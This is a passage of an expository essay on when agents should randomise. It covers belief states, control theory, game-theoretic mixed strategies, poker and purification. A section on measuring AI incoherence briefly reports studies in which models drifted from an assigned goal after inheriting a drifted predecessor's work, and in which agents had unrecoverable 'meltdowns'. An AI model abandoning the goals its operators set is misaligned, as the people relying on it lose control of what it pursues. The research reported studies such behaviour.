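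Their solution splits the agent into two parts. The first maintains a *belief state*, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. Suppose the agent holds belief *b*, takes action *a* and then observes *o*. Its new probability for state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*),

where *O* is the chance of that observation if the action has led to *s*′, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The second part of the agent chooses an action on the basis of the belief state.

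A correctly updated belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to where it is now. The current belief and action therefore determine the probabilities of the next belief, just as the current state and action determine those of the next state in an MDP. An action's expected reward is its reward averaged over the belief. So the problem is an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the best policy is again deterministic, with one action for each belief. With finitely many actions and observations, an agent can reach only countably many beliefs from its starting belief, so the technical complications of continuous states do not arise, even though beliefs form a continuum.

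Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent scores +10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After it opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger equally likely to be on either side.

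At the start, opening either door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, and so does tossing a coin between them. Listening is better because it reduces the reward by only 1 and tells the agent more about where the tiger is. If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, its belief in "left" rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Hearing the tiger on the left a second time raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door to about 6.7. In the long run, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then to open the other door. If listening is only 65 per cent reliable, the agent should wait for a difference of five.

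This agent would seem erratic to an observer who could not hear the tiger. It might open a door after two rounds of listening or after eight, and it would open the left door about as often as the right. All of this variation comes from what the agent hears. The agent also doesn't need random experiments to gather information, because it weighs listening against the other actions by its effect on expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues accept, however, that some randomness can help an agent that acts only on its latest observation.

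### Wanting to know less about one's own act

The tiger agent expects to earn least when its belief is near 50/50 and most when it is nearly certain. Kaelbling and colleagues show that in all such problems the best attainable value is a convex function of the belief, so free information never lowers an agent's expected reward.

In the standard theory, an agent should never give anything up to avoid free information about the world. Zollman applies the same idea to an agent's knowledge of its own acts. Deciding by coin reduces that knowledge, and for similar reasons an agent should not take steps to know less about what it will do.

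He also describes how a strict preference for a coin can lead to regret. Suppose a traveller prefers a toss between two flights to taking the one with the short connection, and the coin picks the short connection. By her own standards, she is now worse off. She would rather not have seen the result, and she would like to toss again. A traveller who tossed only because the flights were tied has no such regret, because the flight the coin picks is as good to her as the toss was. The first traveller's regret means that she cannot endorse both the toss and its result, though it does not prove that she was wrong to toss.

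Aumann's remark about serious people and coins is part of a broader attempt to do without deliberate randomising. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, reinterprets the random strategies of game theory as each player's uncertainty about what the others will do, so players may know exactly what they themselves will do.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes was more hostile to randomisation. In a passage Icard quotes, he held that every randomised method has a nonrandomised alternative that "yields better results from the same data, but requires more thinking". Jaynes had a similar complaint about shaking an urn before drawing a ball. He thought that shaking makes the true problem far harder, because the answer then depends on every detail of the motion, and that people then call the result "random" as if that solved the problem.

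The averaging argument supports a slightly weaker claim than Jaynes's, because the nonrandomised method may only match the randomised one. His final clause also concedes a real disadvantage, since thinking takes time that an agent may not have. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, likewise suggested that the need for randomising lies in "the imperfection of actual people".

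### Ties

The averaging argument still allows an agent to break ties with a coin. The traditional example of a tie is Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called selection in such cases *picking*, as when a shopper takes one can of soup from a row of identical cans, and reserved *choosing* for cases where the agent prefers one option. Leibniz thought that some difference between any two options would always turn up, and Montaigne held much the same view, but Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought that true ties exist.

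The ass could save itself by tossing a coin, but a habit of going left would work just as well. Following Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, Zollman points out that coins do not reduce the number of tied options. If two flights are equally good, so is every lottery between them, so allowing coins gives the traveller infinitely many more tied options. If she can pick one of the coins without a reason, she could have picked a flight in the same way. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone also distinguishes picking from holding a lottery. He argues that picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing, but is just as possible and, in the right circumstances, just as desirable.

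Many people dislike tossing a coin even to break a tie. In experiments reported in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), people who agreed that no decisive argument favoured either option still strongly opposed tossing a coin. Italy reached the final of the 1968 European football championship by winning a coin toss after a drawn semi-final, and the organisers disliked this so much that they later replaced the toss with penalty kicks. Icard suggests that the reluctance is strongest when the outcome is important and morally charged.

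In other cases people want a coin toss for the sake of fairness. Zollman describes a father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert. He values the two children equally and wants to treat them fairly, which he cannot do by simply picking one. A toss gives each child the same chance and, as Icard observes of random decisions in general, removes any suspicion of a hidden motive. The father then values the procedure itself. For his daughter, losing a coin toss is a different outcome from being passed over by her father, so the toss is more than a mixture of his two original options, and the averaging argument gives him no reason to avoid it. Zollman doubts that this solves the problem, because once the coin has landed the children are no longer equal, and the one who lost can ask for another toss.

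## How a fixed goal copes with a changing world

An agent with a fixed goal can vary its behaviour a great deal just by responding to what it observes, as the agent listening for the tiger does. Consider a ferry pilot whose goal is to reach a landing stage on the far bank safely and on time. Each of her crossings is different because the current varies, fog comes and goes, and other boats get in the way, but her goal stays the same.

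Much of the variety comes from *feedback*. She compares the boat's position with the line she wants to follow and steers to close the gap. She doesn't need to know what pushed the boat off the line or what will push it next. She also has *contingency plans*, such as using the second stage if the first is occupied. When something happens that she hasn't planned for, she *replans* from the boat's current position. If she is unsure of the depth, she slows down to take a sounding.

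Replanning takes much less work than making a complete contingency plan in advance. With 30 decisions and two possible observations before each, the complete plan has to cover more than a billion histories. A pilot who replans only works out what to do given the observations she has actually made. In the standard theory, she acts as the complete plan would have prescribed, as long as she updates her beliefs correctly and still wants the same thing.

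### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on this kind of regulation, which he called the law of requisite variety and summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, a regulator with *R* possible responses to *D* possible disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*.

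The law concerns only how many different responses a regulator needs to have available. To reduce the number of outcomes, the regulator must also pick the response that suits the disturbance. The slogan therefore doesn't recommend meeting a random world with random behaviour, though it can sound that way.

Suppose the current pushes the ferry *d* metres off its line, where *d* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, and the pilot's steering moves it a further *r* metres. The ferry ends up *d* + *r* metres off the line.

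| Steering | Possible offsets | Variance of the offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, +1 | 2/3 |
| Against the current (*r* = −*d*) | 0 | 0 |
| Random, with the same three values and equal odds | −2 to +2 | 4/3 |
| With the current (*r* = *d*) | −2, 0, +2 | 8/3 |

The last three pilots use exactly the same responses equally often. The differences come from the last term of the formula

Var(*d* + *r*) = Var(*d*) + Var(*r*) + 2 Cov(*d*, *r*).

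Varying the steering always adds Var(*r*), which is 2/3 here. Only a negative covariance, meaning steering against the current, can offset this. Random steering has zero covariance with the current, so it adds a second disturbance to the first.

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published the "good regulator theorem", which many people cite as proof that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem instead shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the uncertainty) of its environment must have a deterministic policy. That policy might be to do the same thing in every state, so it need not be a model of the environment.

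### What information buys a controller

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) worked out how much a controller gains from observing the system. They measured uncertainty in bits of entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Three equally likely pushes from the current have an entropy of 1.58 bits.

Their first theorem concerns open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the system's state. In this case, there is always a single action that reduces entropy at least as much as any random mixture of actions. The result is closely related to the averaging argument. A pilot who cannot see the current leaves the entropy at 1.58 bits if she holds the rudder still, and raises it to 2.20 bits if she steers at random.

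The second theorem covers closed-loop control, in which the controller can respond to what it observes:

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Here Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy, and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that the controller *C* has about the system's state *X*. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that is in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. The controller cannot make the final state any more certain without observing the initial state, but if it can observe that state, it can always make the system end at 0.

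The reduction in entropy can also fall short of the limit. If a gauge shows the pilot only whether the push is +1, she gets 0.92 bits of information. By correcting that push and ignoring the others, she reduces the entropy by 0.67 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that the open-loop term has to be the largest reduction from any starting distribution, because an observation changes the distribution the controller then acts on.

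Touchette and Lloyd treat low entropy as necessary for good control, but not sufficient. A ferry that misses the stage by landing exactly ten metres downstream every time has an entropy of zero. In chaotic systems, where small errors grow at every step, they find that a controller that cannot measure the state is just another source of disturbance.

### When a fixed response is better

An agent that can observe its surroundings may still do better to ignore them. In *Complexity and the Mind in Nature* (1996), Godfrey-Smith, who devised the stop-sign example, argued that flexible behaviour helps an organism when the conditions that matter to it vary but have a stable connection with something it can observe.

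His own driver can illustrate both requirements. With a one in ten chance of a patrol, always stopping was worth −1.1. Suppose that oncoming drivers sometimes flash their headlights, and she stops only when one does. If they flash on 90 per cent of the occasions when there is a patrol and 10 per cent of the others, this policy is worth

0.1 × [0.9 × (−1.1) + 0.1 × (−20)] + 0.9 × 0.1 × (−1.1) ≈ −0.40,

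which is much better than always stopping. If the drivers flash for only half the patrols, it is worth −1.15, and she should go back to stopping every time. If they flash half the time whether or not there is a patrol, it is worth −1.55, exactly as much as tossing a fair coin. To someone deciding what to do, a cue that carries no information is a coin.

Flexibility is also a poor choice when conditions hardly vary. If only one crossing in a thousand has a patrol, always driving through is worth −0.02, while relying on the good version of the headlight signal is worth −0.11 because nearly all the stops it causes are unnecessary.

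### A goal that changes at random

So far only the behaviour has varied. Now suppose the goal changes at random. An agent is working on a ten-step project, and between each step and the next there is a probability of 1/2 that its goal changes and it abandons the work. To finish, it must keep the same goal through all nine intervals, which has a probability of (1/2)⁹ = 1/512. Even if the probability of a change is only 1/10 per interval, it finishes just 39 per cent of the time. An agent that can return to unfinished work does better, but if it divides its steps at random between two projects, each takes about twice as long as it would with full attention.

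Unstable goals also make preparing for the future less worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, the workshop owner did best to service her machine in every period, which was worth 80. Suppose that in each period she now has a 1/2 probability of permanently ceasing to care about money, and that by her present standards nothing earned after that counts. This halves the discount factor to 0.45. Constant servicing is now worth 8/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 14.5, while running the machine hard until it breaks, and never repairing it, is worth 10/(1 − 0.45 × 0.8) ≈ 15.6, so she should neglect the machine even while she still wants the money.

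Other people can exploit an agent like this. Suppose a collector owns one of two paintings, and each night there is a 1/2 chance that their preference between the two switches. A dealer who holds the other painting offers to swap for £1 whenever the collector prefers it. After 100 days the collector has paid about £50 and still has one of the same two paintings. Each swap made sense given that morning's preference. The £50 counts as a loss only because the collector values money every morning, whichever painting they prefer. A collector who saw the pattern could refuse to trade, but would then be acting on a steadier preference that overrides the daily one.

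### Hunger and thirst

Animals are the best argument for changeable goals. They have several drives, including hunger, thirst and fear, and the strongest at any moment largely determines what they do. An animal whose drive to eat always overrode the others would soon die of thirst.

These drives vary with need, however, and a system with a fixed goal can produce the same behaviour. Let *h* be an animal's shortage of food and *t* its shortage of water, and suppose that it always prefers a lower value of *h*² + *t*². At *h* = 3 and *t* = 2 the total is 13. Eating one unit reduces it to 8, and drinking one unit reduces it to 10, so the animal eats. If it then goes for some time without water, drinking becomes the better choice. The animal ranks the possible states of its body in the same way throughout, although its goal might seem to keep changing to an observer who could not measure the shortages.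 If it instead chose between eating and drinking by tossing a coin, it would sometimes drink when it was starving and needed no water.

Some changes in what people want don't fit this pattern, because people also take up interests that meet no earlier need. Those interests aren't random either if they grow out of experience. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be is a different case, because it has a reason to find out.

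### Surprising moves, expected results

An agent with a stable goal may still act in ways that are very hard to predict. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), an essay quoted in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". He thought this was quite different from the unpredictability of a random number generator.

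An onlooker who cannot see the current can guess the ferry pilot's next move correctly only a third of the time, because she steers left, right and straight ahead equally often. Yet the onlooker can be certain that the ferry will end up on its line. A pilot who steered at random would be just as hard to predict, but her ferry would end up on the line only a third of the time.

Yudkowsky also used a similar comparison from chess. A novice watching a grandmaster might think several next moves are plausible. A machine that picked its moves at random according to the novice's probabilities would surprise the novice just as often, but it would lose to the grandmaster. The novice can't be sure of either player's next move, but knows that the grandmaster is likely to win. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero likewise expected their programs to win without knowing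 which moves the programs would make.

Yampolskiy argues that nobody could consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption. At most, this argument rules out predicting everything the system does. A novice can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a piece, and Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than chance. He is more worried that there are many routes to any goal and most have harmful side effects. Someone who can predict only that the system will reach its goal doesn't know which route it will take.

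*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate measures for these two kinds of predictability. Outcome consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task, and trajectory consistency is whether it takes similar steps. An agent can reach the same result by different steps, but this makes its work harder to audit.

### What a capable agent has to know

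An agent can respond well to a changing world only if its behaviour reflects how that world works. Richens and colleagues proved a precise version of this. Their agent is given goals such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals it has in sequence. They assume that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition in the environment with an error of at most

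√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the workshop owner has to run her machine hard 100 times, repairing it when necessary, and must commit at the start to either at most *k* breakdowns or more than *k*. She should choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when it is large. She will switch when *k* is close to 20, from which we can infer that the chance of a breakdown is about 0.2. This goal has a depth of 201, so with δ = 0.1 the formula guarantees an estimate within about 0.04 of the true probability.

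The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains information about these probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

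Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic policy and a fully observable environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. For randomised policies, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two goals would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker: in the workshop example it is about 0.07 instead of 0.04, and if δ is 0.4 it is about 0.10 instead of 0.05.

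Cifuentes finds this reasonable and remarks that randomised policies and algorithms often work without the deeper understanding of a task that a deterministic method would need. An agent that is allowed some failures can make up for not knowing exactly which action is best by randomising. But the closer to optimal it has to be, the less it can rely on this.

With the extension to partial observability, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random after its first move. It needs to know the odds only to decide which of the two goals to aim for. Wandering is enough because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer.

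### Measuring incoherence in AI systems

Several researchers have tried to measure how far AI systems behave as if they had a fixed goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and surveyed 15 people for evidence. One group listed a total of 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. A second group ranked these by intelligence, and a third ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey was small and measured opinions rather than behaviour.

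Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured behaviour. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

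Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench and a set of safety questions. In general, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the higher their error-incoherence, the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that does not fully explain the trend. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

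Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the authors describe that trend as noisy. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Averaging *E* answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to 1/*E*, as theory predicts.

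Error-incoherence can rise just because a model improves. Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the wrong one with probability *e*. If error is the squared distance from the correct answer, the bias term is 2*e*² and the variance is 2*e*(1 − *e*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *e*. It is 0 for a model that is always wrong, 0.5 for one that guesses and 0.9 for one that is right nine times out of ten. Over a whole set of questions, it can also fall as the model improves, if the remaining errors are mostly on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

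*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, makes a similar objection. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be much better to have, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. A co-author conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

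*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. The finding would then depend on the questions as much as on the models. Hägele and colleagues did the hot mess research in summer 2025, on models that are now several generations old.

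A model whose answers vary may still have a stable goal that it pursues unreliably, so other researchers have studied preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent in the largest models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used choices between tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes, and also found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

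*Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes this. It varied the outcomes in graded steps and checked whether preferences changed in the corresponding order. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 58.6 per cent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of seven models' choices predicted their other choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average, but these preferences did not reliably motivate the models' behaviour.

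Long tasks test whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 attempts, the average success rate fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 52.1 per cent on very long ones. The four best models' results varied much more as tasks got longer, while weaker models failed more uniformly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes had a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

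*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether models would abandon an assigned goal. Recent models told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure. When they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

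## Opponents and predictors who anticipate the agent

The averaging argument used one fixed set of probabilities for the states of the world. This suits rain, breakdowns and currents, whose odds do not depend on anyone's guess about how the agent will behave. But the probabilities may not be fixed when an opponent tries to predict the agent. A goalkeeper facing a penalty kick, for example, tries to guess what the kicker will do, so the odds that the kicker faces can depend on the kicker's own policy.

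### A penalty kick

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, explains why the penalty kick suits this kind of analysis. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal line, less than a goalkeeper needs to react and move, so kicker and keeper have to choose at the same moment. Each has few options, and the result is known immediately. Suppose the chance of a goal depends on the two choices as follows, where left and right mean the same sides of the goal for both players.

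| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Kicker shoots right | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Against a keeper who knows his policy, a kicker who always shoots left scores 60 per cent of the time and one who always shoots right scores 70 per cent. A deterministic policy therefore guarantees him 0.70 at most. If he shoots left with probability *k*, his chance of scoring is

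0.60*k* + 0.90(1 − *k*) = 0.90 − 0.30*k* when the keeper dives left, and

0.95*k* + 0.70(1 − *k*) = 0.70 + 0.25*k* when the keeper dives right.

The first figure falls as *k* rises and the second grows, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at *k* = 4/11. Both are then about 0.79. Even if the kicker announced this policy, he would still score about 79 per cent of the time, as long as nobody could foresee which side his chance device would pick. A fair coin guarantees only 0.75, because the keeper could respond by always diving left.

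The keeper can do the same sum. If he dives left with probability 5/11, the kicker scores 79 per cent of the time from either side. So the kicker can make sure of at least 0.79 and the keeper can hold him to 0.79. Without chance devices there would be a gap between their guarantees, since the best deterministic policy for the keeper, always diving left, concedes 0.90 to a kicker who knows about it. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that randomising always closes this gap in a *zero-sum game*, one in which whatever one player gains the other loses, if there are two players with finitely many moves. With *S*(*k*, *g*) as the chance of a goal when the keeper dives left with probability *g*, his *minimax theorem* says that

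max over *k* of min over *g* of *S*(*k*, *g*) = min over *g* of max over *k* of *S*(*k*, *g*).

A kicker who judges each policy by its worst case values the 4/11 mixture more than either deterministic policy, so the kicker's value function is not convex.

The two policies also form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. John Nash showed that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. But equilibrium is a weak reason to randomise. When the keeper dives left with probability 5/11, the kicker scores 79 per cent of the time whatever he does, so, as Zollman observes, he has no positive reason to follow his equilibrium policy. The reason has to come from the guarantee, but standard decision theory gives guarantees no special weight because it ranks policies by expected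 utility alone.

### A kicker with a definite belief

Kadane and Larkey (1982) made the best-known objection of this kind in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They held that a player should use whatever evidence there is to assign probabilities to what the other players will do, and then maximise expected utility as in any other decision. On this view, the difference between zero-sum and other games, which is central to traditional game theory, matters little.

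Suppose the kicker has watched the keeper for a season and thinks he will dive left 60 per cent of the time. Shooting right is then worth 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.82 and shooting left is worth 0.74. The safe policy, the 4/11 mixture, is worth 0.79 whatever the keeper does, so it would score three fewer goals per hundred shots than shooting right. If the kicker puts the chance of a dive to the left at 30 per cent, he should shoot left, which is worth about 0.85. The mixture does as well as the best choice only if his estimate is exactly 5/11. Icard makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors: anyone who thinks an opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than either other move should play paper.

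According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Kadane and Larkey thought that no rule of rationality determines where a player's estimate of what the others will do should come from. They held that whether the other players are rational, and what they want and believe, are questions of fact, and that rational players may well not reach an equilibrium. Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied in the same issue of the journal that this view ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that equilibrium theory can help a player form sensible expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

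Assigning probabilities to an opponent's moves also raises a technical difficulty. Decision theorists usually define a person's probability for an event by the bets she would accept on it. A bet on tomorrow's weather does not affect the weather, but Aumann and Dreze (2005) show in *Assessing Strategic Risk* that a bet on another player's move can change the game. In their example, two players each get 7 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A and nothing if they differ, so one would expect both to choose B. If each also has a side bet that pays 8 when the other chooses A, both choosing A is worth 9 each, while both choosing B is still worth 7. A player who chooses A alone gets nothing, and the other gets 8. It is no longer obvious what they will do, so the side bets cannot measure what each believed about the original game.

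Aumann and Dreze avoid this problem by using only a player's preferences among her own strategies, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over both. If those preferences are consistent, she acts as if she had probabilities for her opponent's moves and maximised expected utility. They conclude that the same reasoning applies to games against people and games against nature. The altered game also shows why playing safe should not be a general rule outside zero-sum games. Choosing B guarantees each player 7 and choosing A guarantees nothing, but if both play safe, they get 7 each instead of the 9 they could have had.

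A kicker with an accurate estimate of *g* never does worse than the minimax guarantee, because the better of his two shots scores at least 79 per cent of the time at every value of *g*. But his estimate can be wrong. If he shoots left because he expects a dive to the right, and the keeper foresees this and dives left, he scores only 60 per cent of the time.

### Opponents who are better at guessing

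Icard describes how a goalkeeper's attempt to predict a shot can undermine itself. The kicker has shot right three times in a row, so the keeper expects another shot to the right. But the kicker may foresee this and shoot left, and may also foresee that the keeper will expect the switch. Each step removes the reason for the one before, and the player who can follow the reasoning further has an advantage.

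A keeper needs only a small predictive advantage to make the chance device worthwhile. Suppose that when the kicker chooses a side deliberately, the keeper guesses it correctly with probability *c*. A shot to the right is then worth 0.90 − 0.20*c* and a shot to the left 0.95 − 0.35*c*. Both are worth less than the chance device's 0.79 once *c* exceeds 6/11 (about 55 per cent). Against a keeper who guesses correctly three times in four, the kicker's best deliberate choice is worth 0.75, so he should use the chance device.

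This is consistent with expected utility theory, since the kicker is still acting on his beliefs. But the way he finds himself deciding to shoot now affects the probability he assigns to a dive to the right. Icard also offers a more modest defence of randomising for players who can't arrive at a sensible estimate before the whistle. He argues that if they run out of time to think and the best option they have found is a random one, they should take it. He quotes the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who valued mixed strategies because they do not "permit us to fall prey to our human frailty".

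A poker player has to *bluff* sometimes, that is, bet on a weak hand, because otherwise her opponents will fold whenever she bets. Zollman reports that many players have the uncanny feeling that a stronger player has seen through every bluff, no matter when they decide to make it. Early writers on poker strategy recommended randomising for this reason. Randomising works only against an opponent who predicts the player's reasoning, so it doesn't help if her hands shake when she bluffs.

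An opponent can learn to predict an agent by playing against her for long enough. Serious poker players may meet for decades, which gives them time to work out the policy of anyone who never changes it. She could keep adapting, but the others may adapt faster. Annie Duke, a professional, found that whenever she changed her game against Erik Seidel, who knew her well, he adjusted more quickly than she did. She switched to a strategy chosen to minimise her maximum loss, and won. One match is weak evidence, given how much luck there is in poker, but the reasoning is sound. A player whose opponent predicts her better than she predicts him does better with a strategy that doesn't rely on out-predicting him.

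Ronald Fisher took a similar precaution with a subject who was not an opponent. A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had been poured into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and recommended presenting them in random order so that she could not use a cue the experimenter had missed. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups got the milk first, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting all eight right. If Fisher had alternated the two kinds, someone who suspected this would have had a 1 in 2 chance, because she would only have had to guess which kind came first.

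### Hidden information in place of a coin

A player can often be unpredictable without any chance device. In 1949 Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed some simplified forms of poker. In Zollman's further simplification of one of these, two players each put in $1. The responder has a face-up card showing a number *y* between 0 and 1. The bettor draws a number *x*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which only he sees. He may bet $2 or check (bet nothing). If he bets, the responder can fold and lose her $1, or match the bet. Unless she folds, the higher number wins.

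The bettor should always bet when his number is the higher one. When it is lower, he does best to bluff with probability (1 − *y*)/2*y*, provided *y* is at least 1/3. If the responder's card shows 0.6, he bluffs on one in three of his losing hands. One third of his bets are then bluffs, and the responder expects to lose $1 whether she folds or calls. The bettor gains 20 cents a game on average. Against a responder who knew his policy, he would lose an average of 20 cents a game if he never bluffed, because she would fold every time he bet, and 60 cents if he always bluffed, because she would always call.

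But he can bluff one time in three without a die, by bluffing whenever his number is below 0.2 and checking whenever it is between 0.2 and 0.6. This deterministic policy earns the same 20 cents even if he tells the responder about it, because she still can't see his card. Any other set of losing cards with the same total length would work as well. Bellman and Blackwell were surprised by the result at first, then explained it by saying that dealing the cards already supplies all the randomness the players need.

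Most games do not deal the players a random card. The economist John Harsanyi's *purification theorem* shows that small private differences in what the players want can do the same job. In the penalty kick, suppose the kicker's preference between the two sides varies a little from day to day, with a stiff ankle or a passing mood. Call this quirk *u*, equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and let it add 0.05*u* to the value he places on shooting left. He knows his own *u* but the keeper doesn't. The keeper has a separate quirk *v*, which adds 0.05*v* to the value he places on diving left. The kicker should shoot left when

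0.95 − 0.35*g* + 0.05*u* > 0.70 + 0.20*g*,

and a similar inequality tells the keeper when to dive left. In equilibrium, the kicker shoots left whenever *u* is above 0.28, and the keeper dives left whenever *v* is above 0.04. From the keeper's point of view, the kicker shoots left 36 per cent of the time. From the kicker's, the keeper dives left 48 per cent of the time. If the quirks are a fifth as large, the figures become 36.2 and 46.0 per cent, and they approach 4/11 and 5/11 as the quirks shrink to nothing.

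Neither player randomises, and apart from exact ties each has one choice that is strictly better for him. This removes the oddity in the original equilibrium, where both players had to keep to exact probabilities although neither had any reason to. Harsanyi's theorem covers most games of interest, but it requires the quirks to be independent. If the same gust of wind inclined the kicker to shoot left and the keeper to dive left, the keeper could use his own inclination to predict the kicker's. Some games with several rounds also have mixed equilibria that do not arise from small quirks in this way.

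*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a deterministic one and leave everybody's expected payoff almost unchanged, whatever the others do. Writers on poker have reached a similar view from practice. A player might base her decision on how many chips her opponent has, or on how long she has been at the table, and an opponent who doesn't know which she is using will find her policy very hard to learn. Zollman knows of no formal analysis of this last claim, and whether it holds presumably depends on how much data the opponent has.

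### How people play

If players are in equilibrium, a kicker should score equally often from both sides, since otherwise he could gain by using the better side more. His choices should also be independent from one kick to the next, since any pattern would help the keeper.

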